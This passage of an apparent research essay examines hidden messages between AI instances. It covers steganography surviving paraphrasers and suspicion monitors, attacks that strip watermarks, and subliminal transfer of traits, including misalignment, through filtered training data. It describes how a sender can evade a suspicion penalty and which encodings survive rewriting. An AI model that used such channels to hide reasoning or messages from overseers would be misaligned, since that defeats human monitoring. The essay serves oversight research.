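With longer strings, not knowing which ones are correct reduces the capacity relatively little, so it is close to f × n. A low average capacity can still allow an occasional complete message. For the experiment's 30-bit strings, a capacity of 2 bits per answer could mean that 8 answers in 100 deliver all 30 bits and the other 92 deliver nothing. Thirty bits are enough to spell "Undine", the submarine in Pryor's letter.

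The formula counts a nearly intact string as a failure. Suppose every 4-bit string arrives with exactly one wrong bit, in a random position. The receiver never recovers a whole string, so f is zero and the formula gives only 0.09 bits. But she can narrow the sixteen possibilities to four, so she actually receives 2 bits.

Roger and Greenblatt acknowledged that their estimate would be too low in such cases. They tried two other ways to calculate capacity and found that the choice made little difference to their results. One of these methods badly underestimated the capacity of some codes. The other gave the highest estimates, but mostly because it counted chance patterns as information. It estimated 0.1 bits of capacity for 256 random 30-bit strings.

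A low score also doesn't show where the message was lost. The sender may have failed to hide it, the paraphraser may have removed it, or the receiver may have misread what was left. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) proposes breaking language-model steganography down by role, which would help separate these cases.

### Under two bits per answer

Before paraphrasing, some codes carried several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. After paraphrasing, almost all carried fewer than 2 bits. Only the codes that most reduced answer quality still carried more than 1 bit, and training would tend to eliminate those.

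The researchers summarized this as at most 3 bits per kilobyte. The shortest answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo's mathematical explanations, averaged 748 bytes. Two bits in 748 bytes is 2.7 per kilobyte, which they presumably rounded to 3. The same model's answers to open-ended requests averaged 1,310 bytes, so 2 bits would be only 1.5 per kilobyte.

Both figures are tiny compared with how much a model's writing can vary. The researchers added up Llama 2's uncertainty about each next piece of text and got an average of 783 bits for an answer to an open-ended request. Two surviving bits are about 0.26% of that.

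Paraphrasing alone did not achieve this for every code. Some senders hid so much in plain view that the result depended on whether the paraphraser recognized it. Roger and Greenblatt give a rough estimate for such a code. Suppose it puts n bits into each answer, and the receiver and the paraphraser each notice the hidden string a fraction q of the time, independently of each other. The string gets through if the receiver notices it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the average is about

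n × q × (1 − q) bits per answer

If the paraphraser and the receiver each independently detect a 30-bit string nine times in ten, about 2.7 bits survive on average, and 7.5 bits survive if each detects it half the time. A paraphraser as good as the receiver at detecting hidden strings can therefore still let a lot through, unless the two tend to detect the same ones.

The researchers responded by penalizing suspicious answers as well as paraphrasing them. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated how suspicious each answer looked, and any that scored above the middle of the scale received the penalty. This ruled out the most blatant code. But a sender that checked its answers against the suspicion test in advance avoided the penalty and still got an average of 2 bits through the paraphraser, with a small loss in quality. The conclusion that 3 bits per kilobyte is hard to exceed therefore depends on both context-aware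 paraphrasing and a penalty for abnormal answers.

### What three bits per kilobyte can carry

At the average word length used earlier for the 25-word forms, a kilobyte of English is about 180 words. Hiding data at 3 bits per kilobyte would require the following amounts of text.

| Hidden message | Bits | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | 0.3 KB | 60 |
| One instruction from a shared list of 4,096 | 12 | 4 KB | 730 |
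| "Plymouth", at five bits per letter | 40 | 13 KB | 2,400 |
| A 128-bit encryption key | 128 | 43 KB | 7,800 |
| A 300-word letter, at one bit per character | 1,650 | 550 KB | 100,000 |

Hiding a key would require a text as long as a long report, and hiding a single letter would require a book. But a thousand messages of 4 KB each could carry about 12,000 bits, enough for more than 90 such keys or seven of the letters. At a thousand such messages a day between two AI instances, the rate would be 0.14 bits per second. That is well below the one bit per second that was acceptable in most settings under the American guideline of 1985, and slightly above the rate at which the guideline recommended that administrators be able to audit a channel.

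These totals assume an ideal error-correcting code that spreads the hidden message over many texts. They also assume that a 4 KB message carries as many hidden bits per kilobyte as the answers in the experiment, most of which were around 1 KB. The rate of 3 bits per kilobyte is the upper end of what the researchers found, so most of their codes would have needed considerably more text.

Roger and Greenblatt concluded that such a low density makes encoded reasoning "mostly useless". This is plausible, but the low density is less reassuring about hidden messages between instances. A model that hides its reasoning needs the intermediate results while it is still solving the problem, and a company can paraphrase each part of a long chain of thought before the model continues. Two instances exchanging a secret may have time to accumulate bits over many messages. They may also need very few bits,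 since one is enough to answer a yes-or-no question they both already have in mind.

### Choices the paraphraser leaves alone

The experiment used Llama 2 and the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, all now several generations old. The researchers thought their hand-built codes might overestimate or underestimate how many hidden bits later models could get past a paraphraser. The estimate could be too high because a program can carry out long calculations that a model can't do while writing, the researchers could give the sender and receiver the same secret settings, and people can spend hundreds of hours refining a code. It could be too low because a very capable model might discover irregularities of language that human designers would miss. The gap between the strongest model in use and the strongest one that can be trusted to paraphrase it could also become too wide for paraphrasing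 to remain effective.

Even a paraphraser that understands a text may be unable to write a suitable replacement. If a model illustrates an abstract idea with an example, a weaker paraphraser may not be able to find another that works as well. The researchers give the extreme case of a large prime number for use in cryptography. The paraphraser might suspect that the choice of number hides something and still be unable to produce a different prime.

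In other cases the paraphraser lacks the information to determine which changes are safe. For example, code may call two functions in succession, and only someone who knows the whole program can tell whether their order can be reversed. The experiment covered prose and mathematics but no code. Roger and Greenblatt expected that code and scientific papers might be harder to paraphrase and might also need reliable standardization, which they hadn't tested.

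They suggested restricting what the sender may write. An evaluator could mark the sender down for using an unusual example where a standard one exists, such as the first on the relevant Wikipedia page, or for using a prime number that doesn't come from a common cryptographic library. Coding rules could fix the order of functions in more places. These measures take choices away from the sender, as a printed card does, but they also prevent an honest model from choosing an unusual example that suits the reader better.

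In one example from Roger and Greenblatt's appendix, the context-aware paraphraser rewords a list of ten benefits of exercise but keeps all ten in the same order. That order alone could carry up to 21.8 bits, more than ten times what survived in almost any answer in the experiment. The choice of benefits also survived, and it is part of the semantic entropy that even an ideal paraphraser preserves. The 2-bit limit therefore applies to the codes the researchers tried, and a code that used the order or choice of items might well have exceeded it.

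The other example is a card problem. The original multiplies 1/52 by 1/4 and gets 1/20, while the paraphrase gives 1/208. The paraphraser corrected the multiplication without being asked, but the result was still wrong because the correct answer to the problem was 1/52. The change would have destroyed a hidden message that depended on the figure 20, but it also means the paraphrase no longer accurately shows what the first model wrote.

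### Newer codes and harder rewriting

Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* reports that paraphrasing nearly destroyed a learned high-rate channel, raising the share of wrong bits from 12.8 to 48.7 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found that signals carried by higher-level choices survived ordinary paraphrasing better than signals in the wording. Telling the paraphraser what to look for weakened the higher-level channel but did not close it.

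The loan summaries of Anwar and colleagues show a similar division. Their results can be converted into bits for comparison with the 2023 experiment, assuming the receiver makes errors equally often in both directions. The code that used "employment" and "job" kept about 0.37 of its one bit after the mild paraphraser and about 0.04 after the aggressive one. The code that presented the same facts as strengths or weaknesses kept the whole bit after both.

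How much the paraphraser rewrites also matters. In the mild paraphrases, 27 to 54 percent of the two-word sequences were new, and the receiver still read five of the six codes with at least 84 percent accuracy. The aggressive paraphraser, which made 68 to 84 percent of the sequences new, weakened all four codes hidden in formatting and wording. A result for one set of paraphrasing instructions may therefore not apply to another.

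### A paraphraser that translates the code

Anwar and colleagues also trained a paraphraser, a step left for later in the 2023 experiment. They used the coin-flip notes, whose code words the Receiver knew but the Sentinel did not. The paraphraser was a small Qwen model from Alibaba, with about 3 billion parameters, and it learned by trial and error, guided by a score.

The score rose as the Receiver's advantage over the Sentinel fell. It dropped if the Receiver gave a wrong answer from the rewritten notes after giving the right one from the originals. Without this penalty, the paraphraser could have eliminated the advantage by making the notes useless to both. For comparison, the researchers trained another paraphraser with the penalty but no reward for reducing the advantage.

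| Notes | Receiver's gain in accuracy | Sentinel's gain in accuracy | Share of the benefit the Sentinel can't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.2 points | 3.5 points | 93% |
| Rewritten, with no reward for closing the gap | 51.2 points | 4.5 points | 91% |
| Rewritten, with a reward for closing the gap | 51.1 points | 48.0 points | 6% |

Training a paraphraser only to preserve the Receiver's answers achieved almost nothing. The reward for closing the gap made the notes nearly as useful to the Sentinel as to the Receiver without making them less useful to the Receiver, because the paraphraser had learned to translate the code into plain language.

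This paraphraser is close to a complete success for an overseer who wants to read a model's reasoning, but it is only half a solution for denying a channel between two instances, because the receiver still gets the message. A wartime censor with such a tool would have known what a prisoner was telling his family, but would still have had to decide whether to stop the letter. The paraphraser would look like a failure on the 2023 measure, which counts what the receiver recovers, regardless of who else can read it.

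The setting was also very favourable. There were only four code words, the notes concerned a simple puzzle, and the researchers could check every answer. They could also test each rewrite on the Receiver throughout training. A company that suspected an unknown code might have a copy of the receiving model, but it wouldn't necessarily know which questions would reveal the code.

### Using paraphrase as a test

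Paraphrasing can also show whether a model depends on hidden reasoning. Anwar and colleagues describe a test that the AI company Anthropic used on its model Claude Opus 4.6. A second model paraphrases reasoning that led Opus 4.6 to correct answers. Anthropic then trains two copies of an earlier version of Opus 4.6, one on the original reasoning and one on the paraphrases. If both copies do equally well on new problems, the exact wording apparently did not matter.

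The two copies may also do equally well because the code survived the paraphrasing and both could have learned it. If the copy trained on the paraphrases does worse, it may lack the code, or the paraphraser may have dropped a useful step of the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues therefore consider the test hard to interpret whatever the result. Their objection relies on the codes they planted in the loan summaries, and they acknowledge that mathematical reasoning may offer fewer ways to hide something in the meaning.

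*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) considers making this kind of test a requirement, so that a model would have to behave and perform about equally well when a paraphraser rewrites all its intermediate reasoning. With a good enough paraphraser, the model could hide few bits in the wording. But the paper warns that a model could be trained to put its real reasoning into the content of a text that appears to be about something else, and a faithful paraphrase would preserve that content.

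### When the sender has met the paraphraser

Roger and Greenblatt assumed that a developer would add the paraphraser after training the sender. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explains why a developer might prefer to use it during training. If the model's reasoning drifts into a form that the paraphraser can't reword without losing some of the meaning, the model will do worse. Training would then push the model back towards reasoning that the paraphraser can reword accurately.

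The same pressure could lead the model to develop a code that survives the paraphraser, since training also rewards any hidden information that gets through and improves the answer. The roadmap cites an experiment in which two language models still communicated after being trained against a paraphraser meant to suppress their hidden messages. The roadmap suggests training the model without a paraphraser and adding one only when the model is in use. If the model develops a code even then, the developer could train it with one paraphraser and use a very different one afterwards, in the hope that a code adapted to the first would not survive the second.

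## Experiments: watermarks under paraphrase

A company that watermarks its model's output adds a statistical signal to the text so that it can recognize the text later. Unlike a censor, it wants the signal to survive rewording. Researchers test watermarks by attacking them with paraphrasers much like those a censor would use, so their results show how well rewriting works against codes that specialists designed to withstand it.

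### Counting green tokens

Many current methods build on a mark that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before the model picks each token, a program uses a secret key and the preceding token to select a random part of the vocabulary, such as a quarter, and labels it green. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can work out which tokens were green and count them. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, and a text of T tokens contains G green ones, the detector calculates

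z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what chance would produce. In 200 tokens of unmarked text, with a quarter of the vocabulary green, about 50 tokens will be green, with a standard deviation of about 6. If 100 are green, z is about 8. Chance produces a z above 4 about three times in 100,000.

Longer texts make even a weak mark detectable. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, calculated how long the text has to be. If green tokens appear 1 + ε times as often as chance predicts, the detector needs

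T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

With a quarter of the vocabulary green and a threshold of 4, this comes to 48/ε² tokens. The detector needs 48 tokens if half of them are green, 1,200 if a paraphraser reduces that share to 30 percent, and 4,800 if the share falls to 27.5 percent.

A paraphraser usually weakens the watermark without erasing it, because it keeps some of the original phrases. When it keeps two neighbouring tokens together, the second is still green if it was green before. Suppose half the original tokens were green and the paraphraser keeps a fifth of the neighbouring pairs. The rest of the new text is green only by chance, at a rate of 25 percent, so the overall green share is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 25 = 30 percent.

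### The results of 2023

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built a paraphraser called DIPPER to test how easily rewording defeats detectors. They trained it on different English translations of the same foreign novels, matched paragraph by paragraph. Users could set how many words it changed and how much it reordered the content.

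DIPPER rewrote each 300-token text once, and the researchers set the detector to flag 1 percent of human writing by mistake. Before paraphrasing, the detector caught every watermarked text from GPT-2 XL, a small OpenAI model. It still caught 97 percent when DIPPER changed about a fifth of the words, 69 percent at the strongest setting for rewording, and 57 percent when DIPPER also reordered the content. The results for a larger model, OPT-13B, were similar.

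These figures can be converted into hidden bits. If a sender watermarks half her texts to mean 1 and leaves the rest unmarked to mean 0, then with 57 percent detection and 1 percent false alarms, each text conveys about a third of a bit, or about 0.3 bits per kilobyte at roughly four characters per token. A receiver who used the exact z-score instead of a yes-or-no verdict would learn somewhat more.

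Kirchenbauer and colleagues then examined how much paraphrased text a detector needs. They had DIPPER and GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite watermarked texts, and compared the scores of marked and unmarked texts. With about 200 tokens, the marked text scored higher in more than 85 percent of pairs. With 600 tokens before paraphrasing, it did so in more than 90 percent, even though GPT-3.5-Turbo often cut the texts to about half their length. Shortening a text removes evidence of the watermark because it leaves fewer tokens to count.

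The researchers also paid 14 graduate students to remove the watermark by hand while keeping the meaning and length, and offered $100 gift certificates for the best work. The students did better than either machine. Even so, the detector could usually find the watermark in their paraphrases after about 800 tokens, with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000.

How well a watermark survives random edits is a poor guide to how well it survives paraphrasing. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) could detect their watermark in 35 tokens after randomly changing 40 to 50 percent of them, but some automated paraphrasing weakened it more. The watermark was also much weaker in responses where the model had less choice of wording. Only about a quarter of these responses, typically around 100 tokens long, were reliably detectable even before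 any changes.

### Marks that carry a message

These marks only indicate that a particular model wrote a text. A multi-bit mark also carries a message, such as a user's account number. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which every token helps convey every bit. For each bit, the key randomly splits the vocabulary into two halves, one for 0 and one for 1. The program favours tokens in the correct half for as many bits as possible. To read the message, a decoder takes a majority vote of the tokens on each bit.

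Paraphrasing usually damages a watermark's message more than the evidence that a watermark is present. *MirrorMark* (2026) compares several schemes that hide 36 bits in 400 tokens. After paraphrasing, their decoders read between 51 and 62 percent of the bits correctly, while guessing would get 50 percent. If we treat each bit as a synonym that the censor swaps with a fixed probability, these accuracies correspond to between 0.01 and 1 surviving bit per kilobyte. At the top rate, a 36-bit account number would need about 36 kilobytes of text. *StealthInk* (2025) also reports a clear drop in accuracy for every scheme it tests, with 24 bits hidden in 300 tokens.

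A code learned by training did much better. In *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers* (2024, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025), Xu, Jia and colleagues trained two small language models to reword text in subtly different ways, one for 0 and the other for 1, and a third model to tell their sentences apart. The message determines which of the first two models rewords each sentence, so each sentence carries one bit. On average, a text of 128 tokens, or about half a kilobyte, carried 5.57 bits, and the decoder read 95.6 percent of them correctly. After allowing for errors, that is about 8 bits per kilobyte.

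The researchers then had other models rewrite the texts. They tested both the original code and a version whose decoder had been trained on altered text.

| Rewriting | Bits read correctly | Surviving bits per kilobyte | Bits read correctly after practice | Surviving bits per kilobyte after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Spanish and back | 82% | 3.5 | 90% | 5.8 |
| Paraphrase by Pegasus | 74% | 1.9 | 86% | 4.7 |
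| Paraphrase by Llama 2 | 71% | 1.5 | 85% | 4.2 |

The rates are calculated assuming four characters per token, independent errors, ideal error correction and the same 5.57 bits per text in both versions. All three rates after practice are above the 3 bits per kilobyte that Roger and Greenblatt found hard to exceed in 2023.

However, the two experiments placed different demands on the sender. Xu and colleagues rewarded their models for keeping the meaning, but the examples they print contain serious errors. In a report on federal pensions, "50 percent" became "five percent". A sentence saying that most people have diarrhoea once or twice a year became a claim that people get sick more often than they used to. Roger and Greenblatt's judge would probably have penalized such changes. The paraphrasing was also fairly light. Llama 2 received a short, generic instruction not to summarize, and it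 had no question it could use to identify and remove irrelevant passages.

Xu and colleagues doubt that any watermark of this kind can withstand every paraphrase, because a rewriter might happen to restore the text as it was before the marking. Reading the texts for signs of the code would not have helped a censor much. When the researchers gave a GPT model ten sentences of each type, it sorted new sentences correctly 57 percent of the time.

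A censor can also train a paraphraser to remove watermarks. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a multi-bit mark that partly survives mild rewording, but reports that this robustness did not extend to a paraphraser trained to remove green-token marks.

Designers have tried to make their marks less dependent on neighbouring words. With many green-token marks, changing one word also changes the colours of the words after it. *AliMark* (2026) instead uses one fixed secret sequence of bits for the whole text and encodes it sentence by sentence. The detector tries several ways of dividing the rewritten text to find the best fit with the sequence, so merged sentences are less likely to make detection fail. *HiMark* (October 2026) also claims robustness against paraphrasing for a multi-bit mark.

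### The argument that no mark is safe

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues argue that better design cannot solve the problem. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without seriously harming the quality of the text, and they prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The attacker does not need to have the key or even know which scheme produced the mark.

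The attack assumes that the attacker can check whether a changed text still answers the original request as well as before. It also assumes that he can make small random changes that have some chance of preserving the text's quality, and that a long series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other. The attacker takes a random walk through the possible answers: he makes a change, keeps it if the quality has not fallen, and repeats.

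After enough steps of the walk, the text no longer depends on the starting text, and so no longer depends on the secret key. The detector then flags it only at its false alarm rate, as it would any text written without the key. If that rate is 10 percent, the simplest version of the theorem guarantees that the attack succeeds about 45 percent of the time. A version with stronger conditions raises the guarantee to close to 90 percent.

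Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three watermarks in text from Llama 2. A weaker model repeatedly replaced short passages, and other models rejected changes that lowered the quality. The average z-scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7, below the usual threshold for a 5 percent false alarm rate. GPT-4 rated the rewritten texts only slightly worse than the originals. When the weaker model wrote 40 texts alone, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked version every time. This supports the idea that a model too weak to write the sender's text can still paraphrase it if something checks the quality.

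The attacker in this proof has more freedom than a censor, because he can replace a watermarked essay with a different essay that would get the same grade. A censor who did this to a letter would lose the open message. If the attacker's quality check also rejected any change of meaning, the walk could at best match Motwani and colleagues' ideal paraphraser, which leaves the choice of examples intact.

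### One pass or many

The theorem does not cover a censor who rewrites each message once. His single pass would have to produce wording that does not depend on the original, and real paraphrasers fall short of this, since DIPPER and GPT-3.5-Turbo left some phrases in place. He also cannot reject a bad change and try another unless he adds a quality check. A single pass may still destroy a particular code, as it nearly did with several of the multi-bit marks.

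Many passes may not be enough either. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested whether a long series of edits makes a text independent of its starting point. They took two answers to the same request and repeatedly altered one, making up to 1,000 single-word changes or 100 rewrites of the whole document. They then asked language models which answer the result came from. In all 4,555 tests, at least one model chose correctly.

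This is weaker evidence for the survival of a hidden code than it may seem, because a model can recognize a story by its plot after all the original wording is gone. But it does challenge the theorem's assumption that good answers are connected by a path of other good answers. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* by small edits. Somewhere in the middle, the story would probably stop making sense, and the quality check would reject the edits.

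The attacks removed the watermark from 26 percent of texts on average. Human reviewers thought many of those texts had become worse, and not counting them lowers the success rate to about 10 percent. The best automated quality check was wrong about nearly one edit in five, and such errors add up over a long series of edits. The process was also slow, since one DIPPER rewrite of a whole document took 213 seconds and 100 rewrites would take almost six hours. The study covered only three watermarks and had ten volunteer reviewers, so the percentages may not apply to other watermarks.

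### Keys, samplers and trained decoders

A watermark detector needs the secret key that the program used when it wrote the text. Two AI instances would not automatically share such a key, even if their weights were identical. They could agree on one in a prompt or file that both can read, but the censor might be able to read it too.

Most of these marks also change the probabilities from which the model draws its next token. The company's software controls that step, and an instance normally can't. An instance could instead write several versions of a sentence and send the one that encodes the right bits, much like Anderson and Petitcolas's writer with the beeping word processor. *AliMark* also chooses among candidate sentences. The instance would still need to calculate the bits, perhaps by running a small program, and its operator could notice that.

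The code in the table needs no secret key of this type, but its sender and receiver had to train together. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their method to send hidden messages. Two instances could not easily train together this way unobserved, but a developer might accidentally teach them such a code by training both on a shared task and rewarding them whenever useful information got through the paraphraser.

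Gloaguen and colleagues point out that most published tests give the decoder only watermarked texts and count how many bits it reads correctly. This also makes the receiver's job easier than in real use, where the decoder must first work out whether a text contains a message at all. A receiving instance may know who wrote a text, but it would still need a signal, or an agreement that every text will contain a hidden message, to avoid decoding nonsense from texts that contain none.

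Watermarks may also understate what instances could achieve, because a company wants to mark its model's answers without changing what they say, while a conspiring sender can also vary the content. Content often remains recognizable after rewording, as Krishna and colleagues showed when they proposed an alternative to watermarks. The company would store everything its model wrote and compare any suspect text with the stored texts by meaning. With a database of 15 million texts, this method recognized 80 to 97 percent of paraphrases, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

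If sender and receiver shared such a database and the closest match was always the right one, choosing one text out of 15 million would convey almost 24 bits. But the stored texts covered many subjects, and an instance that has to answer a particular question has far fewer to choose from.

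## Experiments: traits passed through filtered training data

A watermark or a synonym code works only if the receiver can decode it, but text used for training can influence a model without any decoding. Companies often train one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher, because this is a cheap way to pass on the teacher's skills. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that a student can also acquire the teacher's preferences from text unrelated to those preferences.

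### Owls in a list of numbers

Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher model a standing instruction saying that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter removed every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. The students, other copies of the same model, trained on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. The researchers then asked them questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word." Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the students picked owls 48 percentage points more often than the model had before training.

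Training on any numbers might shift a model's favourite animal, so researchers also train control students on lists from a teacher that wasn't told to favour one. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) did this with five small open models in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. On average, the neutral lists raised the probability of the target animal by 0.03 percentage points, and the biased lists raised it by 3. The average rise from the biased lists was about 9 points for the largest Qwen model and less than one for Llama. The effect is real, but often much smaller than in the owl experiment.

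Cloud and colleagues also found that traits passed through computer code and worked solutions to math problems. To test a more worrying trait, they trained a teacher to behave harmfully across many subjects, had it write numbers, and removed those with bad associations. Students trained on the remaining numbers still became misaligned, meaning they acted against what their developers and users wanted. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025), which follows the same approach, lists 666, 911, 187, 13, 420 and 69 as forbidden numbers.

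### Why a shared starting point matters

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student started from different models. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output, whatever its content, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

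A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Teacher and student begin with the same weights, and a small change t gives the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jt, where J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by s = ηJᵀJt, where η is a small positive number. Multiplying the two changes together, weight by weight, and adding up the results gives

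s · t = η|Jt|² ≥ 0

A positive result means that the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction. The result is zero only if the teacher's change does not affect the teacher's output on that prompt, in which case the student does not move at all.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can create a preference. Suppose its output on a number task is a + b, its liking for owls is b, and both weights start at 0. Raising the teacher's b to 1 makes it like owls and also raises its number output to 1. The student, which also starts with both weights at 0, learns to output 1 from the teacher's numbers alone. This training raises both its weights equally, to 0.5, so it now likes owls half as much as the teacher does, although it was never trained on a question about animals. In a student of different origin, the liking for owls might be a − b. The same training would raise both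 weights to 0.5, but the liking would stay at 0.

The theorem covers a small step from a shared starting point, and does not determine how far the student moves or whether its behaviour visibly changes. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. When they cancelled this shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. The directions are partly specific to each model. Applying OLMo's own direction for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

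### Nothing for the censor to cut

Redaction works when the examiner can point to the dangerous passage. Suppose a biased teacher writes a certain number 1.1 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. Nobody could notice the difference in a list of ten numbers. In 10,000 such lists, the number would appear about 1,100 times instead of 1,000, which is more than three standard deviations above chance. As with a weak watermark, the evidence appears in the total, so a filter that checks each list separately has no basis for rejecting any of them.

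Researchers disagree about which property of the number lists transmits the trait. Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers among its replies, which kept every number but broke up the sequences, and transfer fell sharply. That suggests the signal lies in how the numbers follow from each other and from the prompt. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, instead drew numbers independently at the frequencies the biased teacher had used. These lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models.

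According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced most of the trait transfer to rare positions where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the transfer. This is a form of redaction, but finding the positions requires knowing which traits to compare.

Rewording is no easier to apply to arbitrary numbers. A paraphraser can reword a sentence and keep its meaning, but it can change a list of random numbers only by choosing different ones. Replacing the numbers would remove the teacher's influence along with everything else the teacher contributed.

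### Influence without a message

In many of these experiments, the teacher's instructions included "Imbue your answers with your love for the animal", which sounds like a request to hide something. Blank and colleagues showed that this request is unnecessary by removing the instruction and shifting the teacher's internal activity directly. Students trained on the teacher's numbers still acquired the preference.

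The experiments do not show that a model can intend this influence, direct it at a particular reader or choose what to pass on. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that experiments with teachers that favour an animal, such as the owl, can't distinguish a student's liking for it from a general readiness to mention it. According to a Nature Asia press notice about the version that *Nature* published in 2026, the original researchers considered the traits they tested simplistic.

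Even a sender that could choose freely among 16 animals, and whose choice always got through, would pass only 4 bits. Ten thousand lists of ten numbers take up about 500 kilobytes, so this is less than 0.01 bits per kilobyte, compared with the 3 bits per kilobyte that Roger and Greenblatt found hard to exceed. The number of bits is a poor measure of harm, though, if the trait is a general tendency to misbehave. The trait also passes only if the student trains on the text. Two running instances that read each other's messages do not change their weights, so their messages could pass on a trait this way only if a company later used them as training data.

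Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect too fragile to be a stable channel. LoRA saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. They found that transfer was weak when the added set was too small or too large, and vanished when they trained all the original weights. Transfer also depended on context. In one test, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when it had the same standing instruction as in training, and in 13 percent when it had none. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

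### Changing the student's base model

If transfer requires the teacher and student to share a base model, a company could protect the student by starting its training from a different one. Cloud and colleagues found transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) note in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that these two models share their initial weights and differ in later training.

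Tang and colleagues tested which parts of the common ancestry matter, using models whose training history is public. They found that some published models with supposedly different initial weights had the same ones, so they had to train their own. They counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
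|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in design | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared origin is therefore not necessary, but transfer is usually far weaker without one. Exceptions included a rise of 61 points between two models that shared neither initial weights nor data order. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at language.

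Results with larger models were similar. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher that was told to love cats wrote a million number lists. A Qwen student trained on these lists named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. A teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and a student built on the same model became 16.8 points more accurate at counting after training on those answers. A student built on a different model scored 9.5 percent, about the same as its control's 9.3 percent.

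Traits seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text passed on positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City and Stalin, among other subjects. Gisler and colleagues object that associations with the subject remained in that text after filtering, so part of the transfer may have come from hints a careful reader could have found.

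### Paraphrasing the training data

Prasanna and colleagues tested paraphrasing on text that the student also needed to learn from. A Qwen teacher with a hidden liking for an animal answered everyday questions and solved math problems. The student, a Llama model, reworded the teacher's responses before training on them.

| What the student reworded | Answers naming the animal | Accuracy in mathematics |
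|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 77% |
| The questions only | 22% | 78% |
| The teacher's answers, in chunks | 11% | 73% |
| The teacher's answers, whole | 5% | 53% |

Rewording whole answers almost removed the preference, but the student also failed to learn much of the intended skill. Many of the paraphrases were far shorter than the originals, so some of the reduction probably came from lost content. Rewording the answers in chunks preserved more of the skill, but also about a third of the preference.

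Paraphrasing has had mixed results. Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts suppressed transfer through numbers. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried the same on mathematical reasoning, and the trait still transferred in many of their tests. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a deliberate form of the effect that survived even after a different model reworded every sample. The experiments used different teachers, texts and traits, and no study has yet compared them all under the same conditions.

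A paraphraser can also introduce a trait. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal, had it reword neutral sentences, and discarded rewrites that changed the meaning. Student models trained on the rest preferred dolphins 19 points more often, and eagles 11 points more often, than students trained on rewrites by a neutral copy. The effect for owls was not statistically significant. The results were similar when the original sentences insulted the animal, for example by calling dolphins "vicious bullies". Teacher and student were copies of the same model, which is a reason to be cautious about using a copy as a censor.

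### Adding clean data

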